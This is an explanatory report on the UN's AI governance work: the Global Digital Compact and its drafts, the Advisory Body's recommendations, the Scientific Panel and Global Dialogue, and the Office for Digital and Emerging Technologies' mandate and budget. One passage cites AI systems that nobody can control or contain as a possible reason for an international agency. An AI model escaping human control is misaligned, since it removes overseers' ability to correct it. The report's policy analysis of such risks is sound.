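# The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the Global Digital Compact and international AI governance

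## What the UN can and cannot decide, and how it came to work on AI

The United Nations (UN) is an organisation of 193 states, founded in 1945 to keep the peace and to cooperate on problems that cross borders. In September 2024 the member states adopted the Global Digital Compact (the Compact), a non-binding agreement on digital technology annexed to a broader text, the Pact for the Future. In the Compact they committed to creating a scientific panel on artificial intelligence (AI) and a yearly meeting on how to govern the technology. The UN General Assembly established these in August 2025 as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), under resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (the Office) has supported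 the UN's work in this field since 1 January 2025.

None of the three can inspect an AI company or stop the release of a model, because of how governments divided powers among the UN's organs when they wrote its founding treaty.

### The organs and the force of what they issue

That treaty is the United Nations Charter, which gives every member state a seat and one vote in the General Assembly. Article 10 allows the Assembly to discuss any matter within the UN's scope and to make recommendations on it. On a subject such as AI, the Assembly has no further power over governments. The UN's guide for student simulations, *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, states that Assembly resolutions do not legally bind member states. A resolution may repeat duties that states already have, for example under human rights treaties, but those duties come from the treaties.

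The Assembly does take decisions within the organisation. It approves the UN's budget and divides the cost among the members (Article 17), and it may set up subsidiary bodies (Article 22). Decisions on the budget need a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting, while most others need a simple majority. The Assembly can therefore create a panel of scientists and pay for its staff, but it cannot oblige a government or a company to give the panel information.

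Six Main Committees prepare much of the Assembly's work and send it draft resolutions. The Second Committee handles economic and financial questions. The Fifth handles the budget and must have the chance to state what a draft will cost before the Assembly votes on it. Sponsors can also take a draft straight to the full Assembly, as they did with resolution 79/325.

The Security Council can make decisions that bind every member state, but its remit is international peace and security. It has fifteen members, and any of the five permanent ones (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a substantive decision.

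The Secretary-General heads the Secretariat, the UN's civil service. The Secretary-General cannot make rules for states, but can convene experts, publish proposals and bring threats to the peace before the Security Council. Much of the UN's early work on AI began this way, because a Secretary-General can appoint advisers without waiting for governments to negotiate a text.

The specialised agencies are more independent. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, each have their own founding agreement. Under Article 58 of the UN Charter, the UN coordinates them through recommendations, so a resolution passed in New York is not an order to either agency.

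A treaty creates legal obligations, but only for the states that join it. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), a commentary from the American Society of International Law, describes a treaty that the Council of Europe, a regional organisation outside the UN, adopted in May 2024. It was the first binding international agreement on AI, and it requires its parties to take measures to keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

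### Consensus and recorded votes

The Assembly adopts roughly 80 per cent of its resolutions by consensus, which means that no state asks for a vote. Consensus is weaker than unanimity, because a government may dislike several paragraphs, let the text pass, and then explain its reservations in the meeting. A state that wants a vote can ask for a recorded one, in which the UN publishes how each delegation voted. Abstentions do not count towards the majority.

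The preference for consensus shapes what ends up in a text. According to the United Nations' *Action Phase*, a guide to Assembly procedure, one delegation's formal objection is enough to block consensus, and many delegations use that power to extract concessions. Sponsors who lose patience can remove the concessions and try to win a vote instead. On AI, though, winning may achieve little, because the resolution is still a recommendation and the governments that lost the vote have less reason to follow it. A large majority does not make up for losing the support of a country that hosts the leading AI developers.

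### From digital cooperation to two resolutions on AI

The UN's work on AI grew out of a wider interest in digital technology. In 2018 Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. According to the UN's *About the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies*, the panel's 2019 report described what a UN envoy on technology might do. Guterres took up the idea in the 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, which also contained the first proposal for an advisory body on AI. In his 2021 report *Our Common Agenda*, he called for a Global Digital Compact to set out shared principles for the digital world.

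All of this came from the Secretary-General's side. The Assembly adopted its own first resolution on AI, resolution 78/265, without a vote on 21 March 2024. The United States led the drafting, and the resolution had 123 co-sponsors, including China (Lederer, 2024, *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*). The resolution supports "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and ties it to the UN's development goals.

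The resolution's strongest passage, as reported in the UN News article *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, preserved by Global Issues, is a call to stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". The resolution provides no procedure for carrying this out. According to the American Society of International Law's commentary, it creates no rules, starts no work on a binding instrument and proposes no form of international AI governance.

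China led the second text, resolution 78/311, which the Assembly adopted by consensus on 1 July 2024 with American support and more than 140 sponsors. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) concerns the gap between rich and poor countries. It "encourages" states to share knowledge and to transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", which leaves the holder of the technology free to refuse. It gives a specific task and a deadline to only one named official, the Secretary-General, who must report on the difficulties of developing countries "within existing resources". This wording closely reflects the Assembly's powers, since it can instruct its own Secretariat but can only encourage governments. Neither resolution covers military AI.

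The episode also shows that states can join a consensus on wording without settling their disputes. Resolution 78/311 calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. The United States joined the consensus while its own proposed rule to restrict investment in Chinese AI and chips was still pending. On the day the resolution was adopted, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told reporters that the proposed rule did not foster such an environment, Lederer reported.

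### The High-level Advisory Body on AI

The Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body) did the fullest thinking about what the UN should do on AI between the Roadmap's proposal and the Compact. Guterres convened it in October 2023. The UN chose its 39 members, from 33 countries, out of more than 2,000 nominations, according to the press release *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024). The members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, but spoke for themselves rather than their employers. The Advisory Body published an interim report in December 2023 and its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), on 19 September 2024. The final report reflects a majority consensus, so individual members do not necessarily endorse every point in it.

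Its best-known finding concerns who takes part. The members looked at seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN:

- the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, and those of the G20, a group of large economies (both 2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe convention (2022–2024)
- a 2022 declaration by ministers of the Global Partnership on AI
- a 2023 statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies
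- the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024).

Of the UN's 193 member states, 118 were party to none of the seven initiatives. They included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the Western European and Others group. Seven states had joined all seven: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

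That last figure is less informative than it seems, because the seven states are the G7 and the sample includes a G7 statement, so no other state could have scored seven out of seven. The figure of 118 is more reliable, since dropping the G7 statement would not change it. But the count leaves out regional initiatives, and it does not treat a country as involved merely because it belongs to the European Union or the African Union. It also leaves out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and the two Assembly resolutions, in which nearly every state took part. The count shows that most governments had no part in the agreements that the main AI powers made among themselves. It does not show whether taking part would have given them influence over AI developers.

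The members also found the UN's own work scattered. They listed 27 UN-related instruments that may apply to AI. Of these, 23 are binding, including the main human rights covenants and the Biological Weapons Convention. Another 29 documents deal specifically with AI, but none is binding. Governments had therefore written the binding instruments for other purposes, and someone would have to work out how they apply to AI.

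### What states did with the seven recommendations

The Advisory Body made seven recommendations. The table lists them alongside what followed. The chronology comes from the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *Key milestones*, and the information on the Panel's membership comes from Minkara (2026), written for the UN's information centre in Washington.

| Recommendation | What the Advisory Body proposed | What followed by 2026 |
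|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | 30 to 50 independent experts; an annual report, quarterly digests, extra reports on new risks | The Panel: 40 members, a three-year term, an annual report |
| Policy dialogue | Two meetings a year of governments and other participants | The Dialogue: one meeting a year, the first in Geneva in July 2026 |
| Standards exchange | A register of definitions and standards for measuring AI systems | No such body in the chronology |
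| Capacity development network | Linked centres offering training, computing power and data | No such body in the chronology |
| Global fund for AI | Public and private contributions, in money and in kind, for countries that lack AI resources | A report by the Secretary-General on voluntary financing options |
| Global AI data framework | Common principles on the origin and use of training data | No such body in the chronology |
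| AI office | A small office for AI, reporting to the Secretary-General | The Office, with a remit across digital technology |

Governments took up the Panel most fully. They halved the frequency of the Dialogue. On 24 December 2024 the Assembly decided to turn the existing technology envoy's office into one with a broad digital remit, instead of creating a new office for AI alone. The fund shrank most visibly. The Advisory Body had cited estimates that closing the gap in AI capacity would cost between $350 million and $1 billion a year, less than one per cent of private AI investment in 2023. In 2025 the Secretary-General produced a report on how willing donors might pay. The chronology shows no new body for the other three proposals. But it is a short list of milestones and would not include related work that agencies such as ITU may be doing, so it is safer to describe these proposals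 as unfulfilled as institutions than as abandoned.

The Advisory Body more likely influenced the Compact through its interim report and a year of briefings to governments than through its final report. Governments adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024, three days after the final report came out, so negotiators can hardly have based their text on it. Minkara's description of the Panel as the "direct product" of the Advisory Body's recommendation therefore calls for some caution. The Advisory Body's work and the Compact negotiations ran side by side, and the proposals that came through best were for states to hold discussions and read reports.

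### The agency the Advisory Body did not recommend

Guterres's terms of reference had invited the Advisory Body to make detailed recommendations on a new international agency for AI, but its members declined to propose one for the time being. They wrote that member states had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation, and that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement. Their judgement about the case for an agency could change as the technology does.

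They did describe what such an agency might do if governments wanted one. It could set safety standards, monitor AI systems that threaten international peace, investigate incidents and verify that states keep their obligations. The obvious model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power in exchange for guarantees that they will not use it to build weapons. The members thought the comparison was limited. Nuclear energy depends on specific materials, and states control much of the supply. But the most powerful AI capabilities are spread across companies as well as states, and weaponised AI would not be costly to build or hard to hide.

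The atomic agency's inspections rest on safeguards agreements that 182 states have signed. An AI agency with similar powers would also need states' consent, because the Assembly cannot give a new body powers over governments that it does not have itself. The members also pointed to a looser model, the Financial Action Task Force. It sets standards against money laundering without a treaty and relies on peer review and the reputational damage of failing it.

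The report names some developments that might justify a move to an agency: the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain; deployed systems that investigators cannot trace to any person, company or state; and signs of "superintelligence", which the members judged absent from the systems of 2024. They set no test for any of these and did not say who would declare that AI had reached one. They also warned that, given the speed and opacity of AI, waiting for the threat to appear before responding may be too late. They proposed that experts keep a "watching brief" and that the scientific panel commission research on the question. Member states would still decide whether to open formal talks on an agency.

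## What the Global Digital Compact says about AI

The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* is the first annex to General Assembly resolution 79/1, the Pact for the Future. It is only a recommendation, so governments that write "we commit" in it are making each other a political promise that no one can enforce in court.

The Compact has five objectives, which governments tied to the Sustainable Development Goals, the development targets that UN members set themselves for 2030:

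1. close digital divides between and within countries
2. bring more people and firms into the digital economy
3. keep the digital space open and safe, and protect human rights there
4. make approaches to data governance fairer and more compatible
5. improve the international governance of AI.

The opening paragraphs limit the Compact to "the non-military domain". If a company sells the same general-purpose model to hospitals and armies, the Compact covers the hospitals' use but not the armies'. It has no rule for cases where civilian and military uses are hard to separate.

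### The AI objective, paragraph by paragraph

The AI objective covers paragraphs 50 to 63. Much of its opening lists things that governments "recognize", meaning that they accept a statement but do not commit to act on it. They recognise the need for a "balanced, inclusive and risk-based approach" in which all countries are fully represented (paragraph 50), and acknowledge work under way elsewhere and the need to make national frameworks compatible (paragraph 51). They commit to share the benefits of AI and reduce its risks in line with international law, "taking into account" UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics (paragraph 52). They also say they will govern AI "in the public interest", a phrase they do not define (paragraph 53). Paragraph 54 gives the UN "an important role" in international AI governance, alongside other bodies.

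Paragraph 55 is more active, with governments saying that they "will" assess where AI is heading, support compatibility between national approaches, help developing countries build capacity, and promote "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight". The last comes closest to AI safety. But the paragraph does not distinguish between passing a strict law and hosting a conference, so a government could claim to have promoted oversight by doing either.

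Paragraph 56 contains the two commitments that an outsider can check. Governments commit to establishing the Panel, which is to make evidence-based assessments of the impact, risks and opportunities of AI. They also commit to starting the Dialogue, which is open to governments and all relevant stakeholders. The Dialogue is to meet "in the margins" of existing UN conferences, which limits its cost and its standing. Under paragraph 57, the President of the General Assembly, whom member states elect each year to chair their meetings, was to appoint two co-facilitators, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Co-facilitators are diplomats who run a negotiation on behalf of all members. Their work led to resolution 79/325.

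In paragraph 58, governments "call on" standards organisations to cooperate on AI standards that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights. Many of these organisations are independent of governments, and the paragraph does not oblige any state to adopt their standards. In paragraph 59, governments support AI systems that preserve linguistic and cultural diversity.

In paragraphs 60 to 62, on capacity-building, governments "encourage" partnerships that would give developing countries training, open AI models, training data and computing power, and say they will use existing UN channels for this. In paragraph 63, they encourage investment, particularly from companies and philanthropists, and ask the Secretary-General to work out voluntary financing options, but no government pledges a sum.

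Some of the Compact's provisions for AI developers are outside its AI objective. Under the third objective, governments call on technology companies to counter harmful AI-generated content and to tell the public how they are doing so. The suggested measures include labelling, watermarking and safeguards in model training. The Compact does not ask developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) to test models before release, report incidents or let outsiders inspect their work.

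An operational commitment specifies who must do what, by when, and how others will check it. The Compact's paragraphs on the Panel, the Dialogue and the financing report, which all concern the UN's own institutions and processes, come near that standard, but it has no comparable detail in its paragraphs on how governments and companies should treat AI systems.

### What changed between the drafts

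Rwanda and Sweden were the Compact's first co-facilitators, and Zambia later replaced Rwanda, according to Digital Watch's online guide, *Global Digital Compact*. After more than a year of public consultations, the co-facilitators produced the first full text, known as the zero draft, in spring 2024. Digital Watch reproduces this draft and the first revision, from May. Two more revisions followed, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), dated 26 June, and its *GDC Rev 3* (2024), dated 11 July. The paragraphs on AI in the July draft were almost the same as in the final text.

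| | Zero draft | First revision (May) | Second revision (26 June) | Final text (September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | Reports every six months, with early warnings if needed | Reports, at no set interval | Annual reports | No reporting interval |
| Dialogue | Yearly, with experts from companies, civil society and government AI safety institutes | A yearly "contact group" of government experts on AI safety and governance | Yearly, for member states, with stakeholders' input | Governments and all stakeholders, at no set interval |
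| Safety standards | Support for harmonising them | Support for making them interoperable | Support for making them interoperable | Sharing best practices on AI governance |
| Money for AI capacity | A global fund, $100 million at launch in 2025 | The same fund and sum | A global fund, no sum | A report on voluntary financing options |
| UN's role in AI governance | "Central" | "Vital" | "Critical" | "Important" |
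| New UN office | A "dedicated office" | A proposal for an office in the Secretariat | A commitment to set up a "lean office" | A request for a proposal |
| Review of the Compact | Every two years from the 80th session (2025–26) | One meeting in the 81st session | One meeting in the 82nd session | One meeting in the 82nd session |

The final text drops most of the zero draft's specific language on AI safety, though it keeps safety as a quality that standards should have. The dropped provisions would have had the Panel issue early warnings and brought government AI safety institutes into the Dialogue to promote safety standards developed through the AI summits.

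Some changes went the other way. The second revision made the Dialogue a meeting of member states, and the third reopened it to everyone else. The adjective for the UN's role was weakened, but what the UN might do expanded from "supporting" AI governance in the zero draft to "shaping, enabling and supporting" it in the final text. Resolution 79/325, adopted after the Compact, restored an annual report by the Panel and an annual Dialogue.

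The talks became less open as they became harder. In July the co-facilitators sent governments a draft under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless someone objects by a deadline. ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, gives the deadline as 16 July, four days after the draft was circulated. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, an emeritus professor of internet policy, wrote in DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024) that more than ten states objected. He listed the United States, Russia, the European Union and the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, among the objectors. Western governments criticised the passages on AI, data and follow-up because they proposed new institutions and processes. These governments wanted more support for an existing body, the Internet Governance Forum.

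Unlike the earlier revisions, the July draft was still not public on 19 July, when civil society groups complained about it in ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024). It is therefore hard to say which government asked for which change. The proposed AI fund had already been dropped from the July text before anyone broke the silence procedure, so that week's objections cannot explain its removal, though earlier pressure might.

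### Adoption and the Russian amendment

Governments adopted the Pact and the Compact together on 22 September 2024, after a dispute at the opening of the summit. Russia, whose supporters included Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea and Syria, proposed an amendment stating that the UN shall not intervene in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. Russia also complained that the negotiations had lacked transparency, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024). The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly not consider the amendment.

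The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, including China, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* lists the seven as the six states above and Sudan. The Assembly then adopted the texts without a vote. The Russian news agency TASS reported that Russia announced it was "distancing itself from the consensus" on both. China's foreign ministry welcomed the Compact the next day and said that the UN should be the main channel for global digital governance.

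The figure of 143 is the number of states that voted not to reopen the Pact over a clause on sovereignty. No state had to vote on the AI paragraphs, so the figure does not measure support for them.

### Endorsement and tracking

Governments carry out the Compact in their own countries, according to their own laws and priorities. Companies, universities, civil society groups and other organisations had no vote on it but may endorse it. An endorser accepts the Compact's vision and principles, can choose which objectives to support, and describes what it is doing or plans to do towards them, according to the *Global Digital Compact News Update* from the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports an open internet. By the end of 2024 the UN had received endorsements from 93 countries, and the total number of endorsements later passed 600. That total is a poor measure of commitment, because the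 UN list includes private individuals alongside trade associations and charities. The Internet Society decided against endorsing the Compact while it waited for details of how the UN would carry it out, according to its *Global Digital Compact (GDC) Endorsement Decision*.

A UN working group on digital technologies, chaired jointly by the Office and ITU, tracks work on the Compact. In a statement by the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (2025), an official explained that most of the paragraphs the group deals with are addressed to governments, which the UN can help with research, coordination and contacts. Others give the UN itself a task, such as setting up a group on data governance. The Secretary-General also had to produce an "implementation map" showing who is doing what. The map relies on what participants choose to send in, and the official acknowledged that its usefulness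 would depend on the quality and breadth of that information.

The Office's account of the first year, in UNCTAD's slides *The Global Digital Compact Year 1*, mostly lists activities. More than 35 UN entities take part in the working group, which leads on 13 of the Pact's milestones and supports 58 others. The data governance group had met three times. A coalition on AI skills had 10,000 participants, and international summits on AI standards took place in 2024 and 2025. The slides do not report whether any government changed a law or budget because of the Compact.

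The Panel and the Dialogue both exist, the Secretary-General has delivered the financing report, and the Panel published a preliminary report in 2026, according to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The UN and its members have therefore carried out the AI tasks set in paragraphs 56, 57 and 63 within about two years of the Compact's adoption. Nobody has agreed what would count as progress toward the promises in paragraph 55 on transparency, accountability and human oversight.

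The Friedrich Naumann Foundation was more hopeful in 2024, describing the Compact's objectives as quantifiable and measurable, so that its impact would be clearly visible. But the final text dropped numerical targets from the zero draft, which gives reason to doubt this. The zero draft set a minimum internet speed of 10 megabits per second, a ceiling on the price of basic broadband, and a goal of basic digital skills for 80 per cent of people. The final text asks for "sufficient speeds", affordable prices and "maximum coverage" of basic skills. The AI objective lost its only such figure, the $100 million for the fund.

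### Did the Compact centralise digital policy in New York?

Before the Compact, much of the UN's digital work followed from the World Summit on the Information Society, held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. The summit led to the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly meeting where engineers, companies and civil society discuss internet policy with governments. It also divided the follow-up work into themed "action lines" and put agencies such as ITU and UNESCO in charge of them. Many people in these forums saw the Compact as a competitor run from New York, where governments negotiate among themselves.

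Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee, who helped create the internet and the World Wide Web, were among those who protested during the talks. They wrote in an open letter, reported by Devex, that some of the proposals "can be read to mandate more centralized governance". The DNS Research Federation, which studies the internet's naming system, had a narrower concern. In *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024), it found that the August draft gave the World Summit process a smaller part in tracking the Compact, and warned that in the worst case governments might later make the older process subordinate to the new one. The Federation also objected to how the talks were run. Outsiders had no formal chance to comment between May and late August, and were then limited to two-minute statements.

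Defenders of the Compact could point to its text, in which governments promise to "harness existing processes" and call the Internet Governance Forum the "primary" multistakeholder platform on internet governance. The co-facilitators also decided early against creating a Digital Cooperation Forum, which ICANN counted as a success for the technical community. At a meeting on implementation in June 2025, UNESCO's Guilherme Canela De Souza argued that work could begin at once because the Compact built on existing frameworks (summarized in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #48 Implementation of the Global Digital Compact* (2025)).

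Governments settled part of the argument in December 2025, when they completed a twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), resolution 80/173, gave the Internet Governance Forum a permanent mandate and kept the action lines. It also connected the World Summit process to the Compact. The agencies in charge of action lines must draw up plans that link their work to the Compact's commitments, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*. The UN Group on the Information Society, a coordinating body with ITU as its secretariat, had to prepare a joint road map for a UN commission on science and technology to consider in 2026. The road map's stated purpose, according to the resolution as quoted by ITU, is a "unified, resource-efficient approach"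 that avoids duplication.

The fear that the Compact would displace the Internet Governance Forum has therefore not come true so far, but the centre of the UN's political work on AI has moved towards the General Assembly. During the review, the Group of 77 asked for stronger commitments on AI capacity-building and technology transfer, while the European Union and others wanted the World Summit framework to stay neutral between technologies and consistent with the Compact's approach to AI. Global Partners Digital (2025) reported that the result was closer to the second position and left AI governance largely to the processes that the Compact had set in motion. The shift towards the General Assembly came partly at the request of governments that had objected to new institutions in July 2024. It centralised only a discussion and a scientific assessment, neither of which can take decisions away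 from national regulators.

The complaint about closed negotiations is harder to answer, because the Compact promises meaningful participation by all stakeholders, but the last months of negotiations were the least open part of the process.

### The 2027 review

Governments agreed to hold a "high-level review" of the Compact during the General Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The review will draw on a progress report by the Secretary-General, for which the UN planned to begin collecting information by 30 June 2026. During the 81st session, from September 2026 to September 2027, the President of the Assembly is to appoint co-facilitators to consult governments on how the meeting should work. *Follow-up and review action 13*, a public UN tracker, lists these steps. The Compact's zero draft had asked governments to negotiate a "Progress Declaration" for each review. The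 final Compact does not require one, so the co-facilitators will have to find out whether governments want to agree on anything at the end of the review.

Schoemaker (2026) says in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* that the review's importance may depend on its scope. A narrow review would check the Compact paragraph by paragraph. A broad one would also examine the arrangements that have developed around it, such as the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China and 28 other members founded in Shanghai in July 2026, and the American-led Pax Silica effort on AI supply chains. These groups choose their own members, whereas a UN review is open to every state and may be the only place where governments with little to trade can question the others.

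Schoemaker works at the United Nations University and has a professional interest in a strong UN role, but the article also criticises what the UN has built. By September 2026 this included the Panel's first report, a capacity-building network with centres nominated in more than twenty countries, and a proposal for a $3 billion global fund for AI. The fund, which is still only a proposal, would be thirty times the sum that governments removed from the Compact in 2024. Schoemaker writes that the initiatives "share a secretariat, but little else" and that many governments lack the staff or travel money to use the seats they already have.

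One of the article's suggestions is peer review, in which governments examine each other's records and publish what they find. The UN already does this for human rights through the Universal Periodic Review, and the International Monetary Fund regularly examines its members' economies. Neither process needs the power to punish. Before governments could use this method to examine each other on "robust human oversight" of AI, they would have to agree on what a state with robust oversight does, which they avoided doing in 2024. The same problem runs through the Compact's fifth objective.

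## The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and its work

The Office is a small team in the UN Secretariat that reports to the Secretary-General. It follows up on the Compact, supports the Dialogue and the Panel, and serves as the UN's contact point on digital technology. In 2025 it had six posts in the UN's regular budget, which member states must fund through yearly contributions.

### How the Envoy's office became a permanent one

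Guterres wrote in a 2018 strategy that he intended to appoint an envoy on technology, and he appointed the first in 2021. Donors paid for the core posts in the Envoy's office. In paragraph 72 of the Compact, governments asked Guterres to propose a new office that would take over the Envoy's activities and resources and do more to coordinate the UN's digital work.

On 8 November 2024, Guterres requested $2.69 million and 16 posts for the Office in 2025, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*. This was part of a wider request for money to carry out the Pact for the Future. Six existing posts would move from donor funding to the regular budget, and ten would be new. The plan put six people in a front office in New York, three in a coordination unit in Geneva and seven in a policy section, mostly in New York.

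The request went first to the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions (ACABQ), which examines spending proposals on the Assembly's behalf. In its report, *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (United Nations, 2024), ACABQ supported the six transfers and opposed all ten new posts. It wanted a better explanation of what the policy section would do, and a full map of the UN's existing coordination groups before the Office grew.

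Governments had little time to debate this, because ACABQ's report is dated 16 December and the Fifth Committee took it up in the last days of its session. The British delegate was disappointed by the cuts, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Delegates Support Proposed Funding to Implement Pact for Future*. The American delegate supported the Pact but regretted that the request had arrived so late. The European Union's representative complained that delegates had ACABQ's papers only in English.

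On 24 December the Assembly approved $2.9 million to carry out the whole Pact in 2025, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations. Guterres had asked for $8.5 million. The decision also created seven new posts, but none went to the Office. They match the seven posts listed under the UN's political affairs department in the United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025). The Office began work on 1 January 2025 with the six transferred posts. The UN Digital Library lists resolution 79/258 as the Office's legal basis.

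The change still meant that the Office's core posts no longer depended on a foundation or government renewing a grant. Its mandate also grew. The Envoy's office already advised UN leaders, worked with outside organisations and arranged policy discussions. The Assembly's decision added following up on the Compact and a broader role in coordinating UN agencies.

The scope of the office's mandate is less clear, because the UN has no single definition of "emerging technologies". Governments had asked for a flexible name and remit that could cover new developments. AI is therefore only part of the office's work, alongside subjects such as quantum technology, data and internet access.

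### The five areas of work

The Office, which uses the name UN ODET, lists five areas of work on its website. The first is advising the Secretary-General and other senior UN officials on what the organisation should do. For this, staff follow developments in AI and other technologies and carry out policy research. Much of the advice is private, so outsiders have little basis for judging its quality.

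The Office's second role is to act as a contact point. A small country's mission to the UN may have one diplomat covering technology along with several other subjects, who can go to the Office instead of approaching a dozen agencies. Companies, universities and civil society groups can do the same. The Office also introduces people to each other and holds events, including an open-source week in June 2026 and UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026 in New York that September. The resulting contacts and partnerships are hard to count.

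The third is support for policy discussions. When governments decide to hold a discussion, the Office helps organise it and bring in people from outside government. It supports the Internet Governance Forum in this way and now also the Dialogue, whose first session took place in Geneva in July 2026.

The Office's role in the Panel gives it more influence. Together with ITU and UNESCO, it reviewed the candidates before the Secretary-General recommended 40 names to the Assembly. The three bodies could not appoint anyone, but their review affected which scientists governments were asked to approve. The Office also seems to help the Panel publish its work. *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, an entry in the UN Innovation Network's online library, lists a Panel brief from November 2026 under the Office's name. The Panel's experts are independent, so the Office more likely provided administrative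 support than wrote the brief.

The fourth area is coordination within the UN. Agencies tell the Office what they are doing, and the Office looks for gaps, duplication and chances to work together. In 2021, the Envoy's office and the UN's economic and social department surveyed more than 40 UN bodies for this purpose and received over 500 submissions on digital projects. The Envoy's office used the results to help decide where to concentrate its own work. Agencies can also run joint projects through the Digital Cooperation Fund, which donors pay into.

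The fifth area is the Compact itself. Governments, agencies and others submit descriptions of their projects, which the Office collects in an online portal. The Office counts 2,426 initiatives there. This figure measures participation, because it includes every submitted initiative regardless of what the initiative achieves.

The Office has also tried to make the Compact easier for governments to use at home. In February 2025 one of its officials described talks with UN resident coordinators, the organisation's senior representatives in individual countries, about templates for national plans. Such templates could help a ministry that supports the Compact but does not know where to start. The official also suggested pilot discussions in which governments and local internet groups would choose priorities.

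### What the Office cannot do

None of the five areas involves regulation. The Office cannot inspect a data centre, license a model, fine a company or order a developer to hand over test results. If a developer ignores its questions, the Office can ask again, tell the Secretary-General or look elsewhere. It therefore learns about frontier AI from published work and from what companies, governments and experts choose to share.

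The Office has no authority over other UN agencies either. The Secretary-General's representatives told ACABQ that it would provide "horizontal facilitation and not hierarchical oversight". This means it can invite ITU and UNESCO to agree on a shared plan but cannot order them to follow it. The representatives also described the Office as an "honest broker" between agencies, a role that depends on the agencies' trust.

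### Money and posts

The regular budget pays for a very small organisation. The figures for 2025 and 2026 come from ACABQ's report and the United Nations' *Revised estimates relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025).

| | Regular budget | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Requested for 2025 | $2.69 million | 16 |
| Approved for 2025 | $1.62 million | 6 |
| First request for 2026 (May 2025) | $1.90 million | 9 |
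| Revised request for 2026 (September 2025) | $1.61 million | 8 |

Salaries and related costs take up about 93 per cent of the revised request for 2026. That leaves roughly $120,000 for everything else, including travel, temporary staff, website work and computers.

These figures leave out voluntary money, on which the Envoy's office had relied heavily. ACABQ's report lists its donors from January 2021 to 20 November 2024:

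- European Union: $1.79 million
- Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American philanthropy: $1.5 million
- the Digital Cooperation Fund: $584,000
- Japan: $321,000
- UNICEF, the UN children's agency: $274,000
- Switzerland: $200,000
- United Kingdom: $195,000
- Gates Foundation: $93,000
- the international organisation of French-speaking countries: $40,000.

The report gives the total as $5.27 million, although the listed sums add up to about $5 million. The two largest donors provided more than 60 per cent of either figure. No AI company appears on the list, which should make it easier for the Office to deal with the industry independently. But losing either of the two largest donors would have caused a large budget shortfall.

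Under the Secretary-General's proposal, the Office would ask each government donor whether to continue or end its agreement, and then draw up a new fundraising strategy. Governments can also contribute by paying for staff. In November 2024 the Envoy's office had two vacancies and nine staff, including three junior professional officers, whom their home governments usually pay for. The regular budget's post count therefore understates how many people do the work.

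Even so, the Office is tiny compared with a national body that tests AI models. In 2023 the British government announced £100 million in start-up funding for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, more than 70 times the Office's regular budget for 2025. The comparison is loose because the British money was not an annual budget, and because the institute's testing requires specialist engineers and a lot of computing power. The Office does not test models, and could not do so on its present budget even if governments allowed it to.

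### The cash shortage and the UN80 reform

The Secretariat cannot count on receiving its full approved budget, because many member states pay late or not in full. They owed the regular budget $760 million at the end of 2024. According to the United Nations budget proposal, the Secretariat began 2025 with a cash deficit of $135 million and by early March was aiming to hold back about $600 million, or 17 per cent, to avoid defaulting on payments. By the end of April, states had paid only half of that year's contributions, the lowest share at that point in seven years.

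The Secretariat responded by restricting spending and hiring, and Guterres warned that its work would suffer. A hiring restriction is riskier for a small office than for a large department. In a team with six regular posts, one vacancy leaves it without a sixth of its permanent staff and perhaps without the only person who knows a subject.

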